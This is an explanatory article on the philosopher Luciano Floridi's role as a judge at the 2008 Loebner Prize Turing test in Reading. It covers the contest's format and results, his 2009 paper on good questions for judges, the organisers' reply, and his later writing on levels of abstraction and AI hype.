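# Luciano Floridi on the Turing test and the 2008 Loebner Prize

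## The Turing test and the 2008 contest at Reading

Luciano Floridi is an Italian philosopher who writes about information, computing and their ethics. On 12 October 2008 he was a judge in a Turing test, a contest in which people exchange typed messages with hidden partners and try to tell the humans from the computer programs. The contest was that year's round of the Loebner Prize, an annual competition, and was held at the University of Reading in England. Floridi and two other judges, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Matteo Turilli, published a short paper arguing that the programs had failed badly and that some of the judges had too. The organisers replied that the three had themselves mistaken machines for humans and humans for machines. Floridi returned to the test several times in later years, while the programs got much better at it.

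### Turing's game and his prediction

The test comes from "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", a 1950 paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless" to discuss, and proposed replacing it with a question about a game. As Bishop (2010) recounts in *The Imitation Game*, he began with a party game for three. An interrogator exchanges typed notes with a man and a woman, both out of sight, and has to work out which is which. The players may lie, and the interrogator may ask about anything. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

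Read literally, this means the machine pretends to be a woman, and a few commentators do read it that way. Bishop thinks the rest of the paper supports a simpler reading, in which an interrogator must say which of two hidden participants is the human and which is the machine. Under the rules in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the interrogator knows the two only as X and Y. The machine tries to get itself named as the person, while the person tries to help the interrogator answer correctly. The interrogator already knows that one of the two is a machine, and so is much harder to fool than a user who suspects nothing.

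Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, or roughly by 2000, people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits to play the game very well. After five minutes of questions, an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of correctly saying which was which. He was more cautious in a BBC radio discussion two years later, where he spoke of at least a hundred years, as Shah and Warwick (2010) recall in *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game*.

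Contest organisers took their pass mark from Turing's forecast. If interrogators are right at most 70% of the time, they are wrong at least 30% of the time, so a program that fools 30% of its judges has done what Turing expected. Andrew (2009), in *AISB Symposium on the Turing Test*, explains this calculation, and ZDNet's *Bots fail to live up to Turing Test* rounds the result to one attempt in three.

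The subtraction is correct, but it gives a pass mark for the forecast and not obviously for the test. Turing was estimating how well machines would do by a certain date. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats the percentage and the length of the conversation as adjustable parameters, which only the forecast fixes. An interrogator who guessed at random would be wrong half the time, so one who is wrong 30% of the time is still telling the machine from the person better than chance. Bishop points out that the five minutes are also ambiguous, since Turing could have meant five minutes for the whole session or for each hidden party.

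### ELIZA and the Loebner Prize

Programs that could take part in a conversation existed long before 2000. The most famous is ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. It used simple rules to find a keyword in what the user had typed, then turned the user's phrase into a question or gave a stock prompt to continue. Many users thought it understood them and even sympathized with them.

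Later chatbots inherited ELIZA's habit of deflecting questions by changing the subject or asking something back when they had no answer. The University of Reading's *Jabberwacky Transcripts* (2008), the official record of one program's conversations in the final, contains nearly pure cases. When a judge asked Jabberwacky whether it would hurt its brain to think about something, it replied, "Tell me about your childhood." When the same judge asked for the capital of Sweden to the power of four, it replied, "What do you know about love?" Floridi, Taddeo and Turilli (2009), in *Turing's Imitation Game*, accept that ELIZA's method could fool some people in a highly specific setting, but argue that it fails completely in an open conversation.

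The Loebner Prize gave such programs a yearly outing. Hugh Loebner, an American with a training in sociology, agreed in 1990 to fund a contest with the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts, and the first one took place in 1991. It had three awards:

- The bronze medal went each year to the most human-like program, with $3,000 in 2008. Bishop stresses that this was a relative prize, which the best entry won however poor it was in absolute terms.
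- The silver medal, with $25,000, was for a program that could pass a longer text-only test and fool at least half the judges, according to the Associated Press report on the news site IOL.
- The gold medal, with $100,000, was for a program that judges could not tell from a human even when the test included sound and images as well as text.

No program ever won silver or gold. Under the rules, the gold medal required far more than a score of 30% at Reading, although Andrew writes that 30% would have earned it.

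The programs had not been getting closer to Turing's forecast in the years before the 2008 contest. From 2004 to 2007, judges compared a program with a human side by side for twenty minutes or more. The highest score any judge gave a program fell from 48 in 2004 to 28 in 2006. Shah (2009), in *2008 Loebner Prize*, blames this format. In 2003, judges had talked to one partner at a time for five minutes, and one judge had rated the winning program "probably a human".

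### How the 2008 contest worked

Huma Shah organised the 2008 contest with Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at Reading who was supervising her doctoral thesis. They thought programs were not ready for twenty minutes beside a human, so they proposed five minutes, with no limit on the topic.

The preliminary round ran through June and July. Thirteen programs entered, eleven over the web and two on disk. More than a hundred judges aged 8 to 64, both experts and non-experts, talked to the programs one at a time, with no human for comparison. Shah remembers a program that invited its judge to ask which is larger, an orange or the moon. The judge asked about a house and a mouse instead, and the program answered incorrectly.

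Warwick and Shah (2016) explain in *The 2008 Reading University Turing Tests* that they invited the six programs that most often scored 50 or over for conversational ability. Alice dropped out because of setup problems, leaving Elbot, Eugene Goostman, Brother Jerome, Jabberwacky and Ultra Hal for the final on 12 October.

In the final, four judges at a time used four terminals. Each judge had a split screen, with one hidden partner on the left and another on the right, and could ask either of them anything. The five minutes covered both conversations, so each partner got about two and a half. Turing's five minutes can be read in two ways, and this one is easier for the machine. The judge then said whether one, both or neither of the partners was a machine. The judge gave a score from 0 to 100 to any partner judged to be a machine, and guessed the sex, age and command of English of any partner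 judged to be human. The judges then changed places, until each had questioned four pairs.

Some of the pairs were controls, made up of two humans or two machines, and the organisers did not tell the judges about them. Warwick and Shah wanted to know whether judges were attending to the replies or just naming one human and one machine every time. Turing described a similar check in a 1952 radio discussion, which Shah and Warwick quote in *Distinguishing AI from Male/Female Dialogue*. He imagined a jury that would sometimes be dealing with a man, so that its members could not answer "machine" each time without thinking. The pairs of two machines came about partly by accident, because Alice's absence left twelve places free. The developers of Elbot and Eugene Goostman, the two best programs of the preliminary round, agreed to let their programs take them.

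Floridi and colleagues called the controls a confusing departure from Turing's test. They learned of the controls only because Turilli became convinced that both of his partners were computers. Their objection has some merit under the 1950 rules, because Turing's interrogator knows that exactly one partner is a machine. The controls also change what counts as success. In Turing's game, a machine can pass for the human only if the interrogator takes the human for the machine. At Reading, a judge could call both partners human, so a program could deceive a judge without the human being mistaken for a machine.

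The final had 24 judges with four pairs each, which makes 96 tests, the same total that Shah and Warwick give. They count 24 human–human pairs. Shah (2010), in *Deception-detection and machine intelligence in practical Turing tests*, counts 60 tests that paired a program with a human, which leaves 12 for pairs of two machines.

| Hidden pair | Tests |
| --- | --- |
| One program and one human (5 programs, 12 judges each) | 60 |
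| Two humans | 24 |
| Two programs | 12 |
| Total | 96 |

The Jabberwacky transcripts suggest fairly clearly that each program has a result out of 12, although there were 24 judges, because it was compared with a human in only one of the final's two sessions. Each session had a jury of twelve. Jabberwacky stayed at one terminal for the whole of the second session, rounds 13 to 24, and a new judge sat down there in every round. The first jury never compared it with a human. If the other terminals worked in the same way, two sessions with four terminals give eight sets of twelve tests, which exactly matches the table: five for the programs, two for the pairs of humans and one for the pair of machines.

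### The results

Elbot deceived three of its 12 judges and won the bronze medal. Its answers did little to hide that it was a machine. When one judge asked how it was doing, it replied that it had poured milk over its breakfast instead of oil, and the breakfast had rusted. Its developer, Fred Roberts, told the Associated Press that Elbot tried to dominate the conversation to avoid subjects it wasn't programmed to discuss. He also said he did not think Elbot was doing "anything like thought".

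Eugene Goostman, a program that played a boy from Odessa, came second. It deceived one judge, Will Pavia, a reporter for *The Times*. Pavia opened by asking both conversation partners whether they were the human or the computer. Eugene answered with a joke about friends who were programmers. The other partner, a woman, answered "What do you think?" and then did not know who Sarah Palin was, though Palin was running for vice president in an American election a few weeks away. Pavia decided that the woman was the machine and that Eugene was an adult woman.

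Elbot deceived three of the 12 judges, or 25%, which was five points short of the organisers' 30% threshold. A fourth deception would have brought it to 33%, so it missed by one judge. The sample is also too small to reveal much about Turing's "average interrogator". A program that deceived 30% of people would deceive three or fewer out of 12 in about half of all such contests. Shah accepted that 12 was a small number but replied that earlier contests had managed fewer, with nine tests for each program in 2003 and four a year from 2004 to 2007. Shah's thesis gives a deception rate of 8.33% for the five finalists together, which is five deceptions in 60 tests.

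Warwick had publicly hoped for more. Goldsmiths' *AISB 2008 Symposium on the Turing Test* (2008) quotes his belief before the event that machines were "getting extremely close" and that a first success at Reading was "a real possibility". This optimism fits poorly with the organisers' private judgement that the programs could not yet cope with the longer format.

The University's account afterwards, printed by Science 2.0 (2008), was nearly as positive. In it, Warwick describes two machines as very close to passing. One had deceived a quarter of its judges, but the runner-up had deceived only one in twelve, which is not close. The release also reports conversational scores of 80 and 90% for the machines, but according to a note at the end, each program had received at least one such score, so these were their best marks and well above their averages.

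The release's further claim that every program fooled at least one judge is inconsistent with the figures in Shah's thesis. Elbot and Eugene account for four of the five deceptions recorded there, so at least two of the other three finalists fooled nobody in a comparison with a human. Counting the machine–machine controls would not change this, because only Elbot and Eugene took part in those.

### Floridi at Reading

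The organisers recruited two juries of journalists, computer scientists, philosophers and local people who had answered the University's press releases. Floridi, who then held posts at Oxford and the University of Hertfordshire, came by invitation, as did Taddeo and Turilli, two members of his research group. The three write that they were excited but very sceptical that any program could pass even a simplified test.

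Floridi also spoke at a symposium on the Turing test, held in the same place on the same day as the contest by the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and Simulation of Behaviour (AISB), a British learned society. Mark Bishop of Goldsmiths, University of London, had organised it as an academic critique of the test. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, Selmer Bringsjord and Michael Wheeler spoke in the morning. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges spoke in the afternoon, followed by Floridi and later by Margaret Boden and Owen Holland. Floridi's talk was titled "The Turing Test as an instance of The Method of Abstraction". Warwick brought the contest scores to the symposium during the day, first 20% and later 25%.

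Floridi did not complete his full share of conversations because he also had to fit in the symposium and some BBC interviews. The three judges together took part in nine tests, instead of the twelve they would have reached had each completed a full turn. Shah and Warwick (2010) give this count in *Hidden interlocutor misidentification in practical Turing Tests*, a reply in which they dispute how well the three had judged.

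Floridi wrote about the experience on his blog the next day, 13 October. He found the meeting perfectly organised and great fun, and he felt that the test was coming home because the Loebner Prize was in England for the first time. England had in fact hosted the contest before, and Shah lists earlier contests at the Science Museum in London in 2001, the University of Surrey in 2003 and University College London in 2006. The 2009 paper opens with almost the same sentence as the blog post but leaves out the claim that this was the first time.

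## The 2009 paper and the organisers' reply

The paper takes up six pages of the journal *Minds and Machines*, and its full title calls the test an impossible challenge "for all machines and some judges". Floridi and colleagues argue that the programs were nowhere near intelligent and that a judge who asked the right questions could tell almost at once. They suspect that any judges who were fooled had probably been asking useless questions.

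### The questions Floridi and his colleagues asked

Floridi began one conversation by asking, "if we shake hands, whose hand am I holding?" The human replied that the conversation should not have mentioned bodily contact. He turned out to be Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, whom the organisers had recruited on the spot. The program, Jabberwacky, answered, "We live in eternity. So, yeah, no. We don't believe."

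In the paper's account, Floridi then said he had a jewellery box in his hand and asked how many CDs he could store in it. Hodges offered some explanation, but the computer "blew it badly". The last question was what was wrong with the sentence "The four capitals of the UK are three, Manchester and Liverpool", and the computer "went bananas".

The University of Reading's transcripts differ from this account in some details. The transcript of Round 13 doesn't name the judge, but it is almost certainly Floridi's conversation, since the handshake question and Jabberwacky's reply both match. The judge asked only the human the jewellery-box question, and the human guessed that a box with "loads of bling" might take a dozen CDs. The judge gave the sentence about the four capitals only to Jabberwacky, which replied, "The fourth Gospel is the best." The judge also asked Jabberwacky three questions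 that the paper leaves out, including how to put a painting on the wall, given a painting, a pair of shoes and a toothbrush.

So the handshake was the only question on which the judge could compare the two partners directly, and even there the wording differed slightly. Jabberwacky still did badly, since it gave a senseless answer to everything, but these differences suggest that Floridi and his colleagues didn't check their account closely against the transcript.

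The most obviously human reply in the round was to a follow-up question rather than a prepared puzzle. The judge asked what "bling" meant, and the partner said it was a disdainful word for cheap jewellery, "as in Ratners", a British chain of jewellers.

Taddeo in particular tried other kinds of question. Some tested simple logic, such as whether Oxford is north of London if London is south of Oxford. Others used texting shorthand ("do u like to have dinner b4 u go to the cinema?") or figures of speech ("how does the colour red smell?"). She also asked for lists, such as three things one could do with a telephone. According to the paper, all these questions immediately showed whether the partner was a human or a machine. The three therefore saw no need for harder methods, such as checking whether a partner remembered its earlier answers.

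The judge in round 14 was probably one of Floridi's co-authors, because the judge opened with the same handshake question and later used "b4" in a question about dinner and the cinema. The judge also asked whether Peter is gay, given that Mark is Robert's son and Peter is Mark's father. The human assumed so but asked whether "father" meant a social or a biological one, while Jabberwacky replied, "And?"

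### Two rules for judges

Floridi and colleagues give judges two rules. The first is to choose questions whose answers are as informative as possible. They compare this to the game of twenty questions, in which the player learns a lot from a good question, whatever the answer. They criticise two questions that judges asked at Reading, "are you a computer?" and "do you believe in God?", because a judge can learn nothing about who is answering from a yes or a no to either. Floridi later called questions of this kind irreversible.

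The second rule is to challenge the "syntactic engine" on the other side, a program that handles words by their form without understanding them. A question is more likely to expose such a program if only someone who understands its meaning, context or implications can answer it. By this standard, "what do you do for a living?" is a poor question, because a program can have a stock answer ready.

A calculation with invented probabilities shows how much the choice of question matters. Suppose a judge thinks a partner is equally likely to be a human or a machine, so the odds that it is human are 1 to 1. After each answer, the judge multiplies those odds by the share of humans who would answer that way, divided by the share of machines that would.

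| Question | Answer | Humans who answer this way | Machines who answer this way | New odds, human to machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Are you a computer?" | "No" | 90% | 90% | 1 to 1 |
| Handshake | Sensible | 90% | 5% | 18 to 1 |
| Handshake | Nonsense | 10% | 95% | 1 to 9.5 |

Asking "Are you a computer?" leaves the judge at 50:50, so it provides no information. With the handshake question, a sensible answer makes the partner about 95% likely to be human, and a nonsensical one makes it about 90% likely to be a machine. On average, the answer provides about 0.62 of the one bit of information the judge needs to be certain which it is.

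Jabberwacky's conversations contain examples of the problem. When a judge asked whether it was a robot, it replied, "No, I'm a human." When another judge asked a human "are you the real one?", the human answered, "As far as I know." Going by these two answers alone, the program sounds more like a person. Jabberwacky also gave a plausible answer when asked about its job, typing error included: "I make sortware." But when the judge asked what sort of software, it replied, "Soup? Taco ain't a soup." The paper is too hard on small talk, because a weak opening question can lead to a strong second one. The weak question does use up time, which a judge with two and a half minutes per partner can hardly spare.

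The calculation also depends on how humans answer, which the paper covers in much less detail. One judge asked both partners whether it would be rude to stick your tongue out at a mirror. This is a good question under the second rule, and Jabberwacky's answer digressed into a remark about brains. But the human answered, "I do not understand that", and when the judge asked what there was not to understand, replied, "All of it." A judge who expects every human to cope with such a question will be far too sure that a partner who fails it is a machine. If only 60% of humans answered it sensibly, a bad answer would make the partner about 70% likely to be a machine, not 90%.

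### Trained judges and longer games

Several speakers at the symposium said that a serious Turing test would have to last much longer. Floridi and his colleagues agreed, partly because typing is slow and partly because the judges had no training. They pointed out that nobody tests a nuclear power station to the same standard as a house's central heating. They did not understand why "the untrained, naïve and often uninformed 'man in the street'" should test for intelligence, whatever Turing had suggested.

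They also proposed running the Loebner Prize more like a chess tournament, with several time limits:

- long games of up to seven hours
- short games of 30 or 60 minutes
- blitz games of 3 to 15 minutes for each player
- bullet games of under three minutes
- one-question games of one minute

By their account, almost all the computers they tested would have failed even the last of these, and they gave those computers a score of zero. "Almost all" does not fit well with another sentence in the paper, where they say that a good first question would almost always be enough to tell human from machine, and add, "It certainly was for us."

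Their scheme would change what the contest measures. Turing's forecast was about an average interrogator after five minutes, so specialists with seven hours could not show whether it had come true, though they could learn much more about what a program can do. Results at several time limits would serve both purposes, which makes the chess proposal more useful than the complaint about amateurs.

### Understanding without consciousness

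The three also disagreed with the view, which seemed to be gaining support at the symposium, that a machine will pass the test only if it is conscious. The subject came up in Owen Holland's talk. Andrew reports that Holland described a robot with an internal model of itself and its surroundings, which it could use to try out a planned action before performing it.

Floridi and colleagues accept that a conscious machine would pass the test, because they think consciousness presupposes intelligence, but they deny that a machine must be conscious to pass. In their view the test is "a matter of semantics and understanding", and consciousness need not play any role. They argue that nobody can yet build a machine that answers a handful of questions, and that planning to build a conscious one is like trying to make something run a hundred metres in under ten seconds so that it will be able to crawl.

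Floridi and colleagues suggest using a separate test for consciousness, in the spirit of Turing, who tested for intelligence without defining it. They refer to one that Floridi had published in the same journal in 2005, in "Consciousness, agents and the knowledge game".

As part of this argument, they concede that software can solve some semantic problems by "intelligence-free means", and cite Google correcting a misspelled search. This weakens their second rule, because a question then exposes a machine only until someone finds a way for it to answer without understanding. The paper gives no reason why a machine could not eventually answer the handshake question this way.

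Their comments on art raise a similar problem. Margaret Boden had suggested using the test to judge machines' artistic skills. The three agreed that people could easily compare a machine's painting or music with a human's, but doubted that the machine was imitating artistic skill. They argued that a program makes no choices and is a tool in the artist's hand, like a very complex paintbrush. By the same reasoning, a program could converse exactly like a human and still understand nothing. Passing the test would then not prove that a machine understands, though failing it would still be evidence that it doesn't.

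### Shah's defence of the contest

Shah first posted an answer to critics on 28 October 2008. She rejects the charge of "zero progress" and the wish to keep the "man in the street" from judging. She does not say who made either point, but both phrases also occur in Floridi's paper. Floridi and his two co-authors were still checking their web sources on 12 November, so she was probably answering his blog post or remarks made on the day of the contest rather than the paper.

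Shah appeals to Turing's words on the judges and the time limit. Turing wrote of an "average interrogator" and of "five minutes", which she takes to mean a test of first impressions. She also thinks everyone should have a say in what intelligent machines are like, since everyone will have to live with them. She asks, "Do we want all robots to be philosophers and computer scientists?" and says she would like hers to umpire international cricket.

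Turing's 1952 radio discussion supports her on the judges. Shah and Warwick quote him saying that the jury "should not be expert about machines". They also cite research on lie detection in which experienced police investigators were no better than lay people at spotting deception, and were more likely to call a statement deceptive. In one experiment with 80 undergraduates, those who saw fifteen-second clips of confessions distinguished true confessions from false ones more accurately than those who saw a minute. These findings are a reason to doubt that training or extra time always helps, but they are fairly weak evidence about chatbots, because viewers detect a liar on film by his manner, whereas judges detect a program when its replies show that it has lost track of the conversation, which is more likely in a longer exchange.

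Shah's answer on "zero progress" is mostly about who is to blame. She writes that chatbot builders are hobbyists without research council funding, while academics write about Turing's test and do nothing to help anyone pass it. She tells critics who call the test meaningless but agree to be judges, "You can't have it both ways". Her complaint about funding is fair, but it doesn't show that the programs had improved.

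Shah and Warwick do make that case in their paper on the five-minute format, where they report "considerable improvement" since ELIZA and say that modern programs could recall things, share information and disclose personal interests. Scott Jensen, a judge in the preliminary round, described a test of recall in a comment under Shah's post. He told the eleven web-based programs that his car was red and asked what colour it was. Three answered correctly, and only Eugene Goostman answered correctly again when he repeated the question later.

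Remembering the colour of a car is progress over ELIZA's method, though not much for four decades. Floridi and his colleagues would hardly have counted it, because their phrase "more or less zero progress" referred to "true AI", meaning machines that understand. Shah's expectations were also modest, and she wrote in the comments that she would probably bet on a program reaching the 30% mark in four or five years if the rules stayed exactly the same.

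### The reply of 2010

Shah and Warwick published the formal reply in *Minds and Machines* in 2010 and criticised the three authors' own record as judges. The three had taken part in nine of the 96 tests. According to Shah and Warwick, they were fooled "on several occasions" into taking a machine for a human and a human for a machine. In their paper, they assumed that these identifications had been correct. Their combined rate of correct identification was under 56%.

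Five correct tests out of nine would be 55.6%, which fits. This is only an inference, and ten correct verdicts on eighteen hidden partners would give the same percentage. On average, a judge who tossed a coin for each partner would get half of the partners right, but both partners right in only a quarter of the tests. Ten partners out of eighteen is therefore barely better than guessing, while five tests out of nine is about twice as good as guessing.

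On either reading, nine tests are too few to show that the three were worse than other judges. An interrogator who was right 70% of the time, Turing's figure, would get five or fewer right in about 27% of nine-test runs. But the three had claimed that their first question was certainly enough, and a few errors refute that.

Judges in these contests mistake humans for machines often enough that the error has a name, the confederate effect, after the hidden humans, who are called "confederates". Shah and Henry, in *The Confederate Effect in Human-Machine Textual Interaction*, gave 99 children and adults transcripts from the 2003 Loebner Prize and found the effect in their verdicts too. In the first contest, in 1991, some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative paragraphs at dictation speed without typing errors. Shah and Warwick (2010), in *From the buzzing in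 Turing’s head to machine intelligence contests*, take this case from three earlier critics, who called the test "a poorly designed experiment, depending entirely on the competence of the judge".

At Reading, Will Pavia mistook a woman for a machine, and another judge made the same mistake about an international student. In the student's conversation, which Shah and Warwick print, he mostly returned the judge's questions, and the judge gave him 60 out of 100 as a machine because he had "missed some questions". The pressure of the contest does not explain all such errors, since Shah found that more than one in three people who read transcripts at leisure also misidentified a hidden party. *Human misidentification in Turing tests* analyses further cases from a contest at Bletchley Park in June 2012.

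Shah and Warwick blame the three judges' errors on a style of questioning they call "power over solidarity". In the study of conversation, a speaker uses power by controlling the exchange, as an examiner does, and solidarity by treating the other person as an equal, swapping information and building some rapport. While the reply was still under review, Shah (2009), in *Practical Turing Tests*, quoted its conclusion that the strategy of power had "resulted in a low correct identification rate".

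The description fits round 13, in which the judge asked Jabberwacky five unrelated test questions in a row. It also fits round 15, which may have been another of the three. The judge in that round asked the human for the square root of 4,598,998, got a rough guess, and wrote, "i expected you to know it". People who are quizzed may joke, dodge the question or object to it, as Hodges did, and a judge looking for a correct answer could mistake that for a program's evasion.

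It is much less clear whether the manner of questioning caused the errors. Nine tests by three judges are too few to separate the effect of style from that of the judges or the partners they happened to get. Friendly conversation also led to an error, as the judge who took the student for a machine had been chatting about science fiction and the rain. A proper comparison would sort all 96 tests by style and count the errors in each group.

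The reply seriously weakens the paper's explanation of why judges were fooled. Floridi and his colleagues had blamed useless questions, and Floridi (2009) made the same point in the title of a two-page magazine piece, *It is not the machine, it's the judge*. Yet the three presumably followed their own rules and were still fooled. Good questions were evidently not enough, either because some programs gave passable answers or because some humans gave odd ones.

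Their advice on choosing questions still holds, regardless of how well they applied it. An answer that humans and machines give equally often cannot help any judge, trained or not, tell them apart. But a judge also needs some idea of how often ordinary people fail a question before treating failure as a sign of a machine, and the paper gives no figures for that.

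## What Floridi took from Turing, 2012 to 2016

In 2012, the centenary of Turing's birth, Floridi turned from the questions judges should ask to what can be learned from Turing's paper about asking questions in general. In *Turing's three philosophical lessons and the philosophy of information*, he warns against reducing Turing's philosophical legacy to the test and against tracing everything people now do and know back to him. He draws three lessons instead, and the first is the most relevant to the test.

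### The first lesson: fix the level of abstraction

Suppose a buyer asks the price of a second-hand car and the dealer answers "5000". The number is exact, but the buyer can't tell the price without knowing whether it is in pounds, dollars or euros. Context usually settles this, since a British dealer will mean pounds, but relying on context can be expensive. NASA lost the $125 million Mars Climate Orbiter because Lockheed Martin's engineers used imperial units for a key operation while the agency's team used metric ones.

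Floridi treats a piece of information as a yes-or-no question together with its answer. In his view, "Is the price of this car 5000? Yes" is defective because the question doesn't specify a unit. Writing "£5000" fixes it by supplying what he calls the level of abstraction.

He had defined the term more exactly in *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test*. A typed variable is a name with a set of values it can take. An "observable" is a typed variable together with a statement of which feature of the thing being described it stands for. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. For example, a wine taster might record colour, acidity and sweetness, while a buyer records vintage, supplier and price. Both describe the same bottle, but the buyer can't work out its price from the taster's notes.

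In the same paper, Floridi describes the imitation game at three levels:

- whether the interrogator was right or wrong
- which hidden player the interrogator took for which
- the full sequence of questions and replies, with the player who gave each reply

A program's success rate requires only the first of these, while the advice to judges about good questions requires the third. The second helps explain the dispute over control pairs at Reading, because the controls raised the number of possible verdicts from two to four, so the judges were answering a different question from the one Turing's interrogator faced.

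On this account, asking "Can machines think?" is like asking the price of a car without naming a currency. Floridi told the book recommendation website Five Books that the question has no answer because we don't know what "think" or even "machine" means. The imitation game provides clear rules and uses human intelligence as the currency, though Floridi thinks animal intelligence or human creativity could also have served. He restates Turing's question as whether a machine counts as thinking at the level of abstraction that the game sets.

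Turing did something slightly different. His replacement question was whether the interrogator would go wrong as often with a machine as with a man and a woman, and it does not mention thinking. Floridi puts the word back in, so his comparison with the car fails. A buyer who learns the currency knows the price, but someone who learns a program's score must still decide whether that score amounts to thinking. Floridi's earlier paper has a better comparison, the driving test. Society sets a test for drivers and accepts the result, rather than defining a good driver by eyesight and reaction times. People could treat the imitation game the same way, but they would have to agree to do so.

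Floridi considers this method "far more important than the wrong predictions" about when machines would pass the test, and more important than any conclusions people should draw if they did. He gives little argument for this ranking, but it follows fairly naturally from the rest of his position. A forecast can fail without damaging the method, which also applies to subjects unrelated to the test, such as emergence and quantum observation. A pass would answer one question at one level, so testing for creativity would require another test. Floridi took this position when programs were still failing badly, so he did not invent it as an excuse after they improved.

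### The other two lessons

The second lesson is about which questions philosophers should work on. In a 2010 talk, Bill Gates asked whether the brightest minds were working on the most important problems, such as poverty, health and education. Floridi asks philosophers the same question. He wants them to develop a philosophy of information, since information technology plays a part in almost all such problems.

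The third lesson is that Turing began a "fourth revolution" in how humans understand themselves. Copernicus removed the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin removed humans from the centre of the biological kingdom, and Freud showed that the mind is not fully transparent to itself. After Turing, humans have to accept that they share the world of information, which Floridi calls the "infosphere", with artificial agents that resemble them in many respects. Floridi admits that Freud himself drew up the list of the first three revolutions, and that this was "rather self-serving".

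### Zenil's response

Hector Zenil (2014), who works on the theory of computation, replied in *Levels of Abstraction and the Apparent Contradictory Philosophical Legacy of Turing and Shannon*. He agrees that the imitation game shows the value of asking a question at the right level, but argues that Turing's other great contribution, the "universal" machine, erases differences between levels. Turing proved that this single machine can do the work of every other computing machine if it has the right program, and it can treat another machine's program as data. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, likewise erased such differences by showing that two symbols are enough to encode any message, so that text, pictures and sound can all take the same form in a computer.

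Zenil resolves the conflict by calling levels a practical necessity and universality a fundamental fact. Nobody can recognise a word processor from its machine code, although it is the same software that people see on their screens. Human memory and understanding are limited, so people have to describe things at a level they can use.

This objection is weaker than it first seems, because Floridi also chooses levels to suit a purpose, as the wine example shows. His first lesson depends only on a question needing a level, whatever the reason. Writing "5000" in binary would still leave it without a currency.

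Zenil also objects to the claim that Turing's prediction was wrong, because Turing later spoke of at least a hundred years. Zenil is right that Turing changed his mind, but that doesn't make the 1950 forecast correct.

### The aubergine bet

By 2015, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had all voiced concern about advanced AI. Floridi answered them in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.*, an essay for a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association. "Singularitarians" expect an artificial superintelligence that could dominate humanity to appear in the foreseeable future. "AItheists" hold that computers only manipulate symbols and so can never think. Floridi says both groups are arguing over a question Turing had called too meaningless to discuss.

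He is much harsher on the Singularitarians. He grants that humanity would be in deep trouble if a superintelligence appeared, but says the same of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. He also denies that the rapid growth of computing power proves anything, because growth that looks exponential can level off. To illustrate this, he borrows a joke from *The Economist*, which extrapolated the weight of farmed turkeys until they dwarfed the planet. He considers true AI logically possible but "utterly implausible", because nobody has any idea how to begin engineering it. He thinks the real danger is that people will misuse machines that outperform them at more and more tasks while being "no cleverer than a toaster". He later developed this idea as agency without intelligence.

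With the Horsemen comparison, Floridi assumes that superintelligence is about as unlikely as the apocalypse, which is what he needs to show. The turkey example is a good reply to anyone who relies on extrapolation alone, but it doesn't show where the growth of computing will stop. His best argument is that nobody knew how to build such a machine, but this was based on the state of knowledge in 2015 and could become outdated.

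Floridi made the bet in reply to Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, who had said on 16 July 2013 that many people in AI expected a computer to pass the Turing test within five years. Floridi distrusted forecasts from people with "abundant financial reasons" to make them. He promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if any program won the Loebner gold medal before 16 July 2018. He wondered whether Gates, Hawking, Musk or Schmidt would accept the bet, each choosing a food they disliked.

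He never had to eat it, because none of the three contests held between the essay and the deadline, in September of 2015, 2016 and 2017, produced a gold medallist. In 2015 the programs fooled none of the four judges, according to Bletchley Park Podcast's *Rory Cellan-Jones* (2015). Cellan-Jones, a BBC correspondent, stumped the programs by talking about slugs in his vegetable garden and a dog called Cabbage.

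The 2018 final came too late, on 8 September. Martin's *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (2018), the organisers' record of how they chose the finalists, is dated 30 July, two weeks after the deadline. When the organisers asked a program called Aidan for consent to record the conversation, it replied, "really, tell me more," and they gave it no points.

The bet was even safer than Floridi made it sound. He wrote that winning gold meant passing the Turing test, but the prize for passing a text-only test was silver. Powers explains in *The Total Turing Test and the Loebner Prize* that Loebner added an audio-visual condition to the gold after critics called the original test too shallow. AISB (2015), which had taken over the contest, confirmed in its January newsletter that the audio-visual stage would begin only once a program had passed the text stage.

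A program could therefore have done exactly what Schmidt described, and won silver, without Floridi losing his bet. A bet on the silver medal would have tested Schmidt's forecast much better. Floridi would have won that bet too, since no program won silver either.

The choice of contest also mattered. Newspapers had already reported that a program passed the Turing test for the first time in 2014, when Eugene Goostman, the runner-up at Reading in 2008, fooled a third of the judges in a separate contest. AISB noted that some scientists were unconvinced by these claims. In its own final that year, judges had 25 minutes for each pair, and no program fooled any of them.

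### The car and the parking space

In January 2016, Floridi made the same argument in the *Financial Times*, in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*. He wrote that there had been "no progress" on the Turing test and that programs still relied on tricks from the 1960s. His example was from the 2015 Loebner Prize, where a judge told the eventual winning program that a car would not fit into a parking space "because it was too small" and asked which thing was too small. The program replied, "I'm not a walking encyclopaedia, you know."

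This is an excellent question by the standards of the 2009 paper. Grammar allows "it" to mean either the car or the space, and the judge relies on the partner to know that a car won't fit into a space smaller than itself. The reply is in the style of ELIZA. The Next Web's *'Chatbot Rose' wins Loebner AI competition, but $100,000 prize remains unclaimed* (2015) reports that the winner was Rose. A year earlier, its developer, Bruce Wilcox, had told AISB that his programs matched "patterns of meaning" and not patterns of words, but Rose did not do this, at least on this question.

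One bad answer is still weak evidence for "no progress". Mitsuku, which had won in 2013, could work out that a person can't eat a tree by looking up what trees are made of and finding wood. ELIZA had no comparable ability. One man built Mitsuku by working on it for an hour or two each night, so the contest mostly measured what hobbyists could write in their spare time.

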